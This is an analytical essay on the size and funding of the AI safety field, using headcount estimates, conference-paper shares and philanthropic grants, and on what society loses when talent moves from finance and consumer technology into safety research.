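A slowdown and more safety research are different remedies, but each depends on the other. If the research takes ten years however many people work on it, and superintelligence is five years away, researchers would need a five-year delay to finish in time. That delay would achieve much less if everyone who could do the research had been waiting for the danger to come closer.

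## How many people and how much money go to the problem

How much safety researchers could do with extra time depends partly on how many of them there are, and nobody knows exactly. The latest estimate, from 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, is that a few thousand people work on major risks from AI. In 2014, Bostrom guessed that six people were working on how to control a superintelligent machine. The new figure is hundreds of times larger, but 80,000 Hours says it includes some people who work on other dangers. The field has grown, but part of the increase comes from counting more kinds of work.

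### Who counted, and what they counted

80,000 Hours put the field at about 300 people in 2022. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised the estimate to 400, with a 90 per cent chance that the true number lay between 200 and 1,000. He counted full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time counted as one. 80,000 Hours now cites a more detailed count from 2025, which added up the staff of organisations that work on AI safety and reached about 1,100.

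| Date | Estimate | Who counted, and what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about 6 | Bostrom, guessing in conversation: people working on the control problem | history |
| 2022 | about 300 | 80,000 Hours: people reducing catastrophic risks from AI | history |
| January 2023 | about 400 | Hilton: full-time equivalents working directly on existential risk from AI | history |
| 2025 | about 1,100 | A published list: full-time equivalents at 113 active organisations or teams | a year old, probably too low |
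| Latest | a few thousand | 80,000 Hours: people working on major AI risks | current, but rough |

Anyone can check the 2025 count, because its compiler published the list. The compiler found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. Some of the entries are wrong. The list counts 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there puts the number at about 18. It counts 25 at a Cambridge centre that also studies ethics and the humanities, where a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant to very advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Several Chinese groups are missing.

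These mistakes partly cancel out. The larger problem is that most people who publish on AI safety don't work for an organisation devoted to it. Two of the main machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, accepted 999 papers on AI safety in 2026. Of the 954 whose full text was available, only 150 had a known link to a safety organisation, a leading laboratory's safety work or one of the field's funders. Headcounts may therefore miss people such as a doctoral student who spends four years on methods for detecting deceptive models.

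The papers also give a rough check on the figure of "a few thousand". If the average paper has five authors and the average author appears on two of the papers, the 999 papers involve about 2,500 people (999 × 5 ÷ 2). Both assumptions are guesses, and many of these authors will spend most of the year on other work. But the estimate would have to be about eight times too high for the number of people who do some safety research to be as low as the 2022 figure of 300.

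Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reached a similar figure from his knowledge of the organisations. He told a reader he was "pretty confident" that the number of people working on misalignment was in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. He also said that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, which were still unpublished. He and 80,000 Hours want more people to enter the field, which gives them some reason to prefer a small number. Their current estimate is more credible because it is much larger than the ones they used to give.

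Estimates for past years have risen too. An earlier version of the organisation count listed fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, but the 2025 version lists more than 100 for the same year, probably because the compiler found people the earlier version had missed. By the standards of the later count, Bostrom's figure of six was almost certainly too low even for 2014. A curve fitted to the 2025 data shows technical staff growing by 21 per cent a year, doubling in a little under four years. That is fast for a profession, but much slower than a jump from six to a few thousand would suggest.

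The balance between technical and governance work has also changed. Hilton thought that about three quarters of his 400 people (roughly 300) did technical research and the rest (roughly 100) worked on strategy, governance and advocacy. The 2025 count has about 620 technical staff and 490 in governance and advocacy, so the technical side roughly doubled while the other side grew almost fivefold. Some of this growth was in government. The count includes 75 people at the UK AI Security Institute (50 of them technical) and 50 at the European AI Office, neither of which existed when Hilton published his estimate. It also includes ten people at the equivalent American agency.

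The figures for the AI companies are the least reliable. The 2025 count lists 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These are an outsider's guesses, and the count includes no governance staff for Anthropic. A company can also move people between safety and product work without announcing it, or have a product team do a safety researcher's job for six months.

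### What counts as safety research

Counts of the field differ severalfold, mainly because people disagree about what belongs in it. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote its own definition because it found no authoritative journal of AI safety and no single category for the subject in the main research repositories. An older CSET brief, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used "AI safety" mainly for technical research on unintended AI behaviour, but still called the term "a fuzzy catch-all". Its definition leaves out legal, political and social research, so applying it to the 2025 count would remove all 490 people in governance and advocacy.

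ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* uses a much broader definition of AI safety, which includes work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias. Silva and Oduro put most work of that kind under AI ethics. The news site Semafor reported that some people in the safety field criticised the wider use of the term and others praised it. The critics have a practical reason to object, because a foundation that reads that tens of thousands of AI safety papers exist may conclude that superintelligence is getting enough attention, even if the papers are about topics such as loan applications. But someone who studies bias can fairly ask why a system that harms people should count as safe.

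It is harder to decide whether training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests counts as work on superintelligence risk. Engineers who train a model not to explain how to make a nerve agent have made it safer, and could reasonably call themselves safety researchers. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developers use the ratings to shape its later behaviour. 80,000 Hours lists this method among technical approaches to power-seeking AI, but warns that it might fail if models become too advanced for people to judge their answers, as a superintelligent model would be.

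An estimate of how many people are making today's models less dangerous should include the engineers, but an estimate of how many are preparing for superintelligence should leave most of them out or count only a small fraction of their time. Employers also have a commercial reason to pay for much of the engineers' work.

Counting security staff causes a similar problem. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Adding them to the 2025 count of technical safety researchers would raise Anthropic's total from 40 to about 190 and the worldwide total from 620 to about 770, an increase of almost a quarter.

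There is a good case for including some of the 150. A laboratory can't control how people use its most capable model if it can't keep the model from being stolen, and the attack on Hugging Face makes it hard to argue that containing AI agents is unrelated to safety. An engineer who keeps customers' payment details private also does useful work, but that work would be needed even if AI never got any better. Outsiders can't count the 150 properly because they don't know how these people divide their days.

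The count is much smaller under the narrowest definition, which includes only agent foundations and AI control. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason, and AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to get round its supervisors. These two headings are about the closest in the 2025 list to what Bostrom meant in 2014. Their active groups have 19 people in total.

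Nineteen is too low a count of the people working on superintelligence. METR had 31 people on the list and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, had 19, but both are listed under evaluations. Many people who work on interpretability hope it will eventually reveal a hidden plan in a model far cleverer than they are. One could argue for 19, 300 or nearly all of the 620, depending on which of today's methods one thinks will still work on a superintelligent machine, and more careful counting can't settle that.

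### The share of research papers

The most widely cited figure for research output, from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, is that about 2 per cent of AI research concerns safety. ETO trained a machine-learning model to pick out articles that matched its broad definition of safety research from a collection of hundreds of millions. It found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, and the yearly number grew by 312 per cent over that period. ETO warns that the model produces some false positives. The total also leaves out private research and articles published only in Chinese.

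The figure is now nearly three years old, and the share at the leading conferences has since grown much larger. A newer classification covers all 55,794 papers that the three big machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, have accepted since 2019. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, with fairness and ethics in a separate category from safety. Safety papers made up 0.3 per cent of accepted papers in 2019, 1.5 per cent in 2023 and 6.1 per cent in 2025. The share for 2026 was 8.3 per cent, not counting NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

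The narrower definition produces a larger share because the two figures divide by different totals. ETO compares safety with all AI research worldwide, including many papers that apply AI to crops or medical scans. The newer figures cover only the conferences where people present new methods for building AI, and safety researchers are concentrated there. The 2025 figure is close to Silva and Oduro's 6.4 per cent for general conferences, which they obtained with a different language model prompt and different venues.

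The two classifications disagree on the details. Silva and Oduro had only 28 papers on scheming, control, dangerous capabilities and biological risks, while the newer classification has 101 under nearly the same four headings. The newer one includes 2026, when such topics were growing, but it covers fewer conferences, so much of the difference must come from how each classifier defined its categories. Even 101 is only 4 per cent of the 2,328 safety papers in the newer classification, of which 657 were about interpretability and 457 about training models to behave as intended.

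Conference papers are a poor guide to the total amount of work on superintelligence, because many researchers publish on blogs or as reports and never submit to a conference. Work at the AI companies is especially hard to measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries to estimate safety's share of research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from what they have published. A commenter said that these companies rarely share research that improves their most capable models. If so, safety makes up a larger share of what they publish than of what they do. The analyst had expected successful results to be published after about six months, but a company has good reason to keep a valuable discovery secret for longer.

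### The money

Money for safety research has grown much faster than the number of people. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, six times as much as in 2024. These figures exclude its biosecurity grants.

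Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026. That averages more than $11 million a day, which exceeds the $10 million from Elon Musk that Bostrom welcomed a decade earlier.

These figures are commitments, and the recipients will spend much of the money in later years. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will get $68 million over three. If the average grant lasts two or three years, $1 billion in commitments means $330 million to $500 million of spending a year. Redwood had ten people in the 2025 count, so to spend its grant it will need to hire many more or buy a lot of computing time. Coefficient Giving is encouraging its strongest grantees to budget for both more computing and higher salaries.

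Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Another $10 million will help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved that grant 12 days after first speaking to him. In 2014 Bostrom quoted a joke about Fields medallists wasting their talent, but a mathematician looking for work now could choose between several jobs in safety research.

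The head of this grantmaking says that staff time is its main constraint and that there are too few people to work on all the promising projects. A grant-maker recruiting for its own field would be likely to say this, but the figures also suggest a shortage of people. Commitments nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, and no estimate shows the number of researchers growing nearly that fast.

Coefficient Giving provided roughly 70 per cent of the philanthropic money in 2025. Judging by public information, other funders gave about $150 million between them, including more than $60 million through Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors. These other funders might give close to $800 million in 2026, but that estimate is much less reliable because it doubles Longview's total for the first half of the year and includes a guess of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that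 owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation's grants for "AI resilience" also cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so only part of the money would go to safety research as defined here.

More money may follow. Anthropic's seven founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 per cent of their shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Coefficient Giving is planning for a wave of new donations, though it doesn't know their size or timing. It is giving so much now partly so that organisations will be ready to use the money.

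Governments spend less. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before their release, is the best funded body of its kind. Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, after the government gave it £240 million in 2025. The American equivalent gets $10 million a year. In late October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years of the institute's present budget, or about $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

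At the same exchange rate, £66 million is about $89 million, almost nine times the American figure. Not all of it concerns superintelligence. Ministers justified the new money mainly by citing cyberattacks and biological threats, and a separate £100 million will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats. But a government that wants to know whether a model can break into a hospital's computers has to employ people who can test very capable models, and those people can also look for other dangerous abilities.

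The largest gap in these figures is how much AI companies spend on safety. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, with detailed accounts of its revenue and costs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary on the prospectus, lists ten main findings, none of which is a safety budget or a number of safety staff. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety, presumably because it is addressing investors. Mint's collection of striking numbers from the prospectus has no figure for safety spending either.

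Even a published figure would be hard to interpret, because one company might include all its security engineers and all the computing used to train a model to refuse requests, while a competitor included neither. A company could make its figure clearer by publishing three separate numbers for research on controlling systems more capable than today's, work on making current products behave as intended, and ordinary security. Outsiders could then decide which ones to add up.

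### How the field compares with what surrounds it

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Doubling that gives $17.9 billion for the year, about 18 times the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit. The real ratio is probably higher, because Anthropic's costs are still rising and Coefficient Giving's grantees won't spend all of that money in one year.

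Anthropic's spending on computing is growing faster than grants from Coefficient Giving, the largest safety funder. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times the bill for the same period in 2025 ($8.95 billion ÷ $2.33 billion), while Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026 will be about 2.8 times those for 2025 ($1 billion ÷ $351 million). According to a New York Times tally reported by The Indian Express, Anthropic has also made agreements worth up to $807 billion over about ten years for computing power, chips and data centres, although some of them are conditional.

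The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic. Much of its computing serves customers who want help with spreadsheets and code, which brings superintelligence closer only by paying for the next model. Some of its computing runs safety experiments. A stricter test would compare spending on safety research with spending on making models more capable, but the companies would have to publish both figures.

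Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, which puts its total costs at $12.65 billion. That is 36 times Coefficient Giving's commitments that year. Anthropic says it puts safety first, and people often count it as part of the safety field. Nobody outside the company can tell whether 1 per cent or 10 per cent of those costs went to safety research, but if the share was even 3 per cent, Anthropic spent more on the subject than the largest foundation did.

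The difference in the number of people is smaller. Mint reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee over the last twelve months was $6.6 million. The company took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and probably around $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Dividing $35 billion by $6.6 million gives an average of about 5,300 employees. If the whole safety field has 3,000 people, Anthropic alone has nearly twice as many, including its salespeople and lawyers. 80,000 Hours makes a similar comparison with the Nature Conservancy, one of many environmental organisations, which has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

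Bostrom compared the field with consumer technology and finance, and some invented numbers illustrate what has changed. Suppose those industries employ 300,000 people with the kind of mathematical training he was looking for. Doubling a field of six in 2014 would have taken one in 50,000 of them, while doubling a field of 3,000 would take one in 100. That is still a small share, but employers would notice the departures, and some would lose several of their best people.

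People who work on present AI harms are even harder to count. The AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, both known mainly for such work, appear in the 2025 safety count with 15 people each, so the same person can easily be counted on both sides. Safety and ethics are now about the same size, judging by Silva and Oduro's figures for conference papers in 2025. A count of everyone who deals with the harms, including banks' fraud investigators and the staff who remove abusive images from websites, would surely be much larger than either, though few of these people would describe their job as working on AI.

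### What is left of "almost nobody"

The claim that almost nobody works on AI safety in general was nearly true in 2014 but is now false. A few thousand people work on major AI risks, philanthropists expect to commit well over a billion dollars in a year, and about one paper in twelve at the leading machine-learning conferences is about safety. Anyone who still quotes the figure of six people, or even 400, to recruit or raise money is using badly outdated numbers.

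The statement is still true when safety research is compared with the effort to build more capable AI. One company's computing bill is many times the largest safety funder's grants, and the gap has widened in the past year. But this comparison alone doesn't show that safety research needs more people. Airlines spend far more on flying aircraft than on investigating crashes, but whether more investigators are needed depends on what they would find.

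The version of the argument closest to what Bostrom meant is that almost nobody works on controlling a machine much more capable than its makers. This still looks roughly right if we count only work that is plainly about that problem, which accounts for dozens of people in the 2025 count and a few per cent of safety papers. The new grants to Redwood and Resolution could change that within a year or two. If we also count interpretability and tests of the most capable models, the number of people is in the hundreds or low thousands. Whether to include this work depends on whether methods that work on today's models will also work on superintelligence, and the people who know most about those methods disagree.

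## What is lost when talent leaves consumer technology and finance

Every recruit to the safety field gives up another job. Bostrom's comparison with consumer technology and finance is reassuring because it suggests that the field could grow without taking anyone from hospitals or malaria charities. This assumes that society loses little when a programmer leaves an advertising company or a trader leaves a trading firm, and that these are the people who move. Economists have studied the first assumption for decades, but there is very little evidence on the second.

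### Getting rich without creating wealth

Economists call it rent seeking when people get rich by capturing existing wealth instead of creating more. Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, argued that every society has enterprising people, and that whether they do anything useful depends heavily on what their society rewards. In ancient Rome, men of rank made money from land, loans and public office, and left much of commerce to former slaves. Cicero, an honest governor, made 2.2 million sesterces in legitimate profits from his term in Cilicia. He once said that 600,000 a year was enough to live in luxury. An ambitious Roman therefore had little reason to improve a workshop. Baumol did not think such examples were conclusive, but they show how a job can pay very well without adding much to what a country produces.

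Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, turned a similar idea into a model. They assume that each generation starts from the best technique of the one before, so that

$$s_t = s_{t-1} \times a_{t-1},$$

where $s$ is the level of technology and $a$ is the ability of the best entrepreneur. Suppose the ablest person in the country could improve its technology by 3 per cent. If she starts a company, productivity grows by 3 per cent per generation. If rent seeking pays her more, and the best remaining entrepreneur can manage only 2 per cent, growth falls to 2 per cent and stays there for as long as the ablest people keep choosing rent seeking. The loss is this large because the model lets one exceptional person set the pace for everyone, which exaggerates how much depends on any individual.

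They tested the idea on 91 countries by comparing what students were studying in 1970 with economic growth up to 1985. Engineering students stood in for entrepreneurs and law students for rent seekers. An extra ten percentage points of students in engineering was associated with 0.5 percentage points more growth a year, and an extra ten in law with 0.3 less, though the result for law could easily be due to chance. The engineering effect disappeared in the full sample once they controlled for investment, schooling, government spending and revolutions. The effect was stronger in the 55 countries with the most students.

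None of these data cover finance. Murphy and colleagues accept that trading brings prices closer to what securities are worth, but they think traders make most of their money by trading with less astute people. If that is right, society would lose much less than a trader's salary when she leaves. The argument does not extend to programmers, since in the model, society would be better off with more engineers.

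### Estimates for whole professions

Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl wanted to know whether taxes could move people into more useful work. In *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (2017), they collected estimates of each profession's spillover, meaning the value it creates or destroys for others beyond what its members earn.

For finance, Lockwood and colleagues used an estimate of how much more investors pay for funds that try to beat the market than for funds that follow it. In their 2015 draft, the difference came to 1.4 per cent of all income in the United States. They counted the whole amount as waste because share and bond prices had become no better at predicting companies' earnings since 1960, despite the enormous growth of finance. Finance workers earned 4.3 per cent of all income, so the spillover was about −33 cents for every dollar they earned. For research, Lockwood and colleagues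 used what people would pay for the extra years of life that medical research makes possible, and assumed that all other research had no spillover.

The estimates changed a lot between versions. The first column below comes from 80,000 Hours' *The social impact of different professions* (2015), which reported Lockwood's early judgements. The last column comes from 80,000 Hours' *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?* (2017), which used an April 2016 version of the paper.

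| Spillover per dollar of pay | Early estimates | November 2015 draft | April 2016 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | −0.5 | −0.33 | −0.3 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.10 | −0.1 |
| Sales and advertising | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Engineering and programming | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Teaching | 4 | 2.28 | 2.0 |
| Research | 2 | 9.28 | 8.8 |

Work in finance can still benefit society despite its negative spillover, because the spillover is added to the value of the work that people pay for. If each dollar of pay reflects a dollar's worth of work and the spillover is −33 cents, the work is worth 67 cents to society. In the 2016 figures, the average person in finance earned about $319,000 and had a spillover of −$104,000, so society would lose about $215,000 a year if that person left. For an engineer or programmer, the loss would be about $147,000, which is $128,000 in pay plus a $19,000 spillover.

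Neither loss is close to zero, although both are small if the alternative is reducing a serious risk of extinction. The estimates also don't support treating finance and consumer technology as one pool of wasted talent, because programmers have a positive spillover, though that estimate is weak because it comes from the study of students in 1970. Lockwood and colleagues used zero for advertising only because they knew of no comprehensive estimate, and in theory its spillover could be positive or negative.

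Lockwood and colleagues call their spillover figures "highly uncertain extrapolations". 80,000 Hours expects most of the true spillovers to be nearer zero, and points out that the figures are averages for whole professions, so finance could do good on average while the newest firms do harm. The loss is also smaller if the employer finds a replacement. When a trader leaves, pay in the industry rises very slightly, which draws someone else in. The industry therefore shrinks by less than one person, but the replacement also leaves a job elsewhere.

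### The race for speed

In one part of finance, clever people do come close to achieving nothing. Two securities that track the same American share index should have nearly the same price, but when the price of one changes, the other takes a few milliseconds to follow. A computer that reacts first can buy at the old price and make a small, nearly certain profit.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Cramton, Budish and Shim used exchange data to study this competition. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit available did not change. Firms got faster over those six years, but the extra speed only affected who collected the money. This is better evidence for Bostrom's comparison than a finance-wide figure, because it shows what additional effort achieves. If an engineer at one of these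 firms had left to work on AI safety, a rival would have won a few more races and investors would hardly have noticed.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) later estimated, in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, that around $5 billion a year is at stake in high-speed trading races in the world's share markets. Earlier researchers could see only the winner's trade, so they could not be sure that a race had taken place. The new study also had the failed attempts, from 2.2 billion messages between firms and the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. The races acted like a tax of half a basis point, or $5 on every $100,000 traded.

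The race business is also small and concentrated. Chicago Booth's *The Empirics of High Frequency Trading* reports that the top six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of wins and losses. A recruiter could therefore find some people whose work has almost no social value at the margin, but probably not enough to staff a field of several thousand. It may be easier to change the market. Cramton and colleagues suggest that exchanges collect orders and process them together, for example every tenth of a second. Being a millisecond faster would then rarely matter, and the engineers would have less reason to stay.

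### What pay and free services leave out

The best reason to expect a well-paid job to be useful is that somebody chooses to pay for it. For this reason, Lockwood and colleagues assume that a job has no spillover, good or bad, unless they find evidence of one. Finance also does useful things, such as processing payments, helping people manage risk, and deciding which borrowers are likely to repay. A mathematician who improves a bank's credit model might help a sound business get a loan, which would benefit the business's workers and customers as well as the bank.

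In *Finance, Talent Allocation, and Growth*, D'Acunto and Frésard (2018) tested the claim that finance does damage by attracting talent. They studied 13 sectors in 24 countries between 1970 and 2005, and compared how fast pay in finance grew with how fast the industry's contribution to the economy grew. When pay grew faster by a typical amount (one standard deviation over five years), the share of graduates in other sectors' workforces fell by only half a percentage point, from an average of 16 per cent. They found no link with later growth, patents, scientific articles or the number of students choosing science and engineering.

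The study gives good reason to doubt that banks have deprived whole economies of talent, but it is weaker evidence about the few people safety researchers would most like to hire. It counts everyone with a degree as talented, so it could miss the loss of a hundred exceptional mathematicians. Its pay data leave out gains from stock options and much of what hedge-fund partners earn. Its measure of finance's contribution also rises when financial firms raise their prices, so overcharging customers makes a bank look more useful.

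Pay can also understate the value of consumer technology, because many of its products are free. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various services for a year. The median was about $17,500 for search engines, $8,400 for email and $320 for social media. Most of these choices were hypothetical, but some participants actually had to give up Facebook for a month to get their money, and their median was about $48. None of this value appears in a programmer's salary or in the usual measures of national income.

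A person may need to be paid to leave a social network only because her friends are still on it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) found that university students would need payment to give up TikTok or Instagram on their own, but on average would pay to have everyone at their university, including them, give it up. A survey that asked only how much they would need to be paid to quit alone would have counted a harm as a benefit.

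The result doesn't carry over to search engines or maps, which are useful even to someone whose friends don't have them. But $17,500 a year is the value of having search at all, and as with British doctors, the average is a poor guide to what one more worker adds. A company with thousands of engineers would still have a good search engine if twenty of them left. The case for moving people out of consumer technology is strongest at large companies with mature products, and it doesn't depend on those products being worthless.

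### Whether traders make good safety researchers

Bostrom's comparison also assumes that someone who is good at trading or app design would be good at AI research. Murphy and colleagues think talent is often general, and give the example of the chemist Lavoisier, whose main occupation was collecting taxes. Lockwood and colleagues go further, assuming in their main calculation that a worker has the same rank in every profession, so someone in the top 1 per cent of financiers would also be in the top 1 per cent of researchers. They admit this is clearly problematic in the short run, because people choose courses of study that suit them.

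The assumption that this talent would transfer to safety research seems about half right. A trader with a strong mathematical background can probably learn machine learning quickly, and a software engineer can build the tools that researchers use to test models. But a trader finds out within days or weeks whether an idea makes money, while a safety researcher may have to choose a question that nobody has stated clearly and work on it for two years without knowing whether the answer will matter. Some excellent traders would be poor at this, and it is hard to tell which ones before they try. Short paid trials would help, and so would jobs in security, which need skills closer to the ones these people already have.

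Lower pay makes people less likely to move into safety work. In 2005, according to Lockwood and colleagues, the top 1 per cent of financiers each earned at least $2.1 million, and the top 1 per cent of researchers at least $400,000. Safety organisations now have much more money, but most still can't match what a successful trading firm pays.

### Where safety researchers come from

People who accept such a pay cut probably care more about doing good than the typical trader does, and many of them would otherwise have become teachers or scientists, or worked for a charity. A safety researcher recruited from the readers of 80,000 Hours, for example, may have turned down a job in global health. Society then loses the kind of work that was supposed to be unaffected in Bostrom's comparison.

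By the 2016 estimates, moving a researcher out of other science costs society about $1.06 million a year ($108,000 in pay plus $950,000 in spillover), five times as much as moving a financier. The spillover figure comes largely from medicine, so it is probably far too high for most subjects. But the researcher's departure would still cost more than the financier's unless that figure were at least about nine times too high.

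Published counts of the safety field list where people work now, but not what they did before or would have done instead. Since most safety papers at the leading conferences have no known link to the field's own organisations, many of their authors are presumably university researchers who would otherwise have studied another part of machine learning. Among recent recruits and grantees, Irving had already worked at AI laboratories, Tsimerman comes from pure mathematics, and Anthropic's 150 reassigned engineers had been working on its products.

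None of these clues suggests that many people have moved from trading desks or social media companies, but there are too few clues to rule it out. Funders could easily find out by asking all new grantees what their previous job was and what the best offer they turned down was.

### When the other job is building AI

In 2014, a mathematician who didn't go into safety research might well have priced securities or selected advertisements instead. Today she might join a company that is trying to build superintelligence. The AI industry has grown very quickly, and Murphy and colleagues describe how such growth can sustain itself. A new technology makes one industry more profitable, the most talented people compete to join its few firms, and their work improves the technology further. Murphy and colleagues had American finance in the 1980s in mind, but their description fits AI at least as well.

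When a researcher moves from training new AI models to safety research, what society gives up depends on how dangerous AI is. If faster AI development makes a catastrophe more likely, society benefits both from her departure and from her safety work. If advanced AI is likely to be safe and to cure diseases sooner, society might lose far more from her departure than from that of someone who works on advertisements. Two people who agree about the value of finance could disagree about whether to hire her for safety research because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. In either case the effect may be small, since an AI company with many good applicants will soon fill her place.

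Safety work can be hard to distinguish from product work, since some of it makes a model easier to sell. Judging what was lost when an employee moved from a product team to a safety team would require knowing which projects the company then delayed.

### A thousand people from trading firms

Suppose that trading firms and hedge funds employ 50,000 people with strong mathematical training, and that 1,000 of them move to a safety field of 3,000. The firms would lose 2 per cent of these staff, while the safety field would grow by a third. This difference makes Bostrom's comparison persuasive, and it would still be large if the figure of 50,000 were wrong by half in either direction.

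If the 1,000 earned the average for finance in the 2016 figures and their employers didn't replace them, society would lose about $215 million a year. If only 300 of them were as good at safety research as the people already doing it, and the others contributed nothing, the field would effectively grow by 10 per cent, and each useful researcher would cost society about $720,000 a year in lost work. That might still be good value, but it is more than three times the cost if everyone's skills transferred.

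The traders' donations could matter more than their work. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 had been giving a tenth of their pay to malaria charities and stop when they take lower salaries. The charities would lose about $3.2 million a year, enough to prevent about 640 deaths at $5,000 per life saved. An appeal to do more good is most likely to succeed with people who already give, so the number of donors among those who move could be higher than 100. A recruiter could limit this loss by choosing good mathematicians who have never given much away, but would probably have to offer them more money.

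## Whether one more researcher achieves more in a small field

One more researcher makes a safety field of 3,000 people about 0.03 per cent bigger. In 2014, when Bostrom counted six people in the field, one more would have made it about 17 per cent bigger. His argument depends on the extra researcher doing far more good in 2014, but that follows from the headcounts only if equal percentage increases in effort solve roughly equal shares of the problem, whatever the size of the field.

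### Three ratios

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, gave this reasoning a mathematical form. He worked at Bostrom's institute, and 80,000 Hours uses a version of his formula, which splits the good done by one more person into importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share solved}} \times \frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{proportional increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{proportional increase in resources}}{\text{extra person}}$$

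Suppose that solving a problem completely would save a million lives, so solving each percentage point of it would save 10,000. Suppose also that 1 per cent more effort solves 0.05 percentage points of the problem. A newcomer to a field of 200 people adds 0.5 per cent to the effort, so she saves 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 250 lives. In a field of 2,000 she would save 25.

On the right-hand side of the equation, "share solved" and "proportional increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving the good done per extra person. The equation is therefore true of every problem, including those where newcomers achieve more when the field is crowded. *Against neglectedness*, a 2017 essay by a writer who posts as Arepo, objects that one could insert and cancel anything in the same way, even the number of dragons in Westeros.

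The formula is useful for comparing problems if tractability varies much less than importance and neglectedness do. Kwa (2022) argues that it does in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*. He starts from a problem that people would have a 10 per cent chance of solving if they doubled their effort. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, for the same chance. Kwa thinks few solvable problems are that hard. With 1,000 times the effort, for example, humanity would probably have much more than a 10 per cent chance of starting a colony on Mars. A single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the first, and such easy opportunities are rare.

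This is a good argument against casually calling one problem a thousand times more tractable than another. But it assumes that each doubling of effort is worth about the same, and Bostrom's argument depends on that assumption.

### What a logarithm implies

If every doubling of a field adds the same amount of progress, progress grows with the logarithm of the number of people. With $N$ people and a constant $k$ that depends on the problem,

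$$P = k \ln N, \qquad \frac{dP}{dN} = \frac{k}{N}.$$

In a field of $N$ people, one more person adds about $k/N$, so growth from 6 people to 1,200 divides the value of one more by 200. The formula is a little rough for tiny fields, where one person is a large increase, and counting whole people gives a factor of about 185. The field as a whole still achieves more, because it has doubled about seven and a half times.

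80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten. A problem with ten full-time staff scores 10, one with 1,000 staff scores 6, and one that receives $1 billion a year scores 4. If staff and money give different scores, the lower one counts. Safety research would have scored about 10 in 2014. It would score about 4 now if philanthropists took no more than a year to spend everything they expect to commit in 2026, a six-point drop that would make it a thousand times less neglected.

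However, headcount is only a proxy for what Cotton-Barratt's model counts, which is all the resources people have ever put into a problem, since a discovery doesn't have to be made again each year. This makes a large difference if there is a deadline. Suppose all that matters is what the field knows on the day superintelligence arrives, and that researchers will have done $Z$ person-years of work by then. One extra person-year adds about $k/Z$, whether someone did it in 2014 or does it now. In this simple model, the seventh researcher achieved no more by joining while the field was tiny than by joining later, except by recruiting others or doing work that later researchers had to build on.

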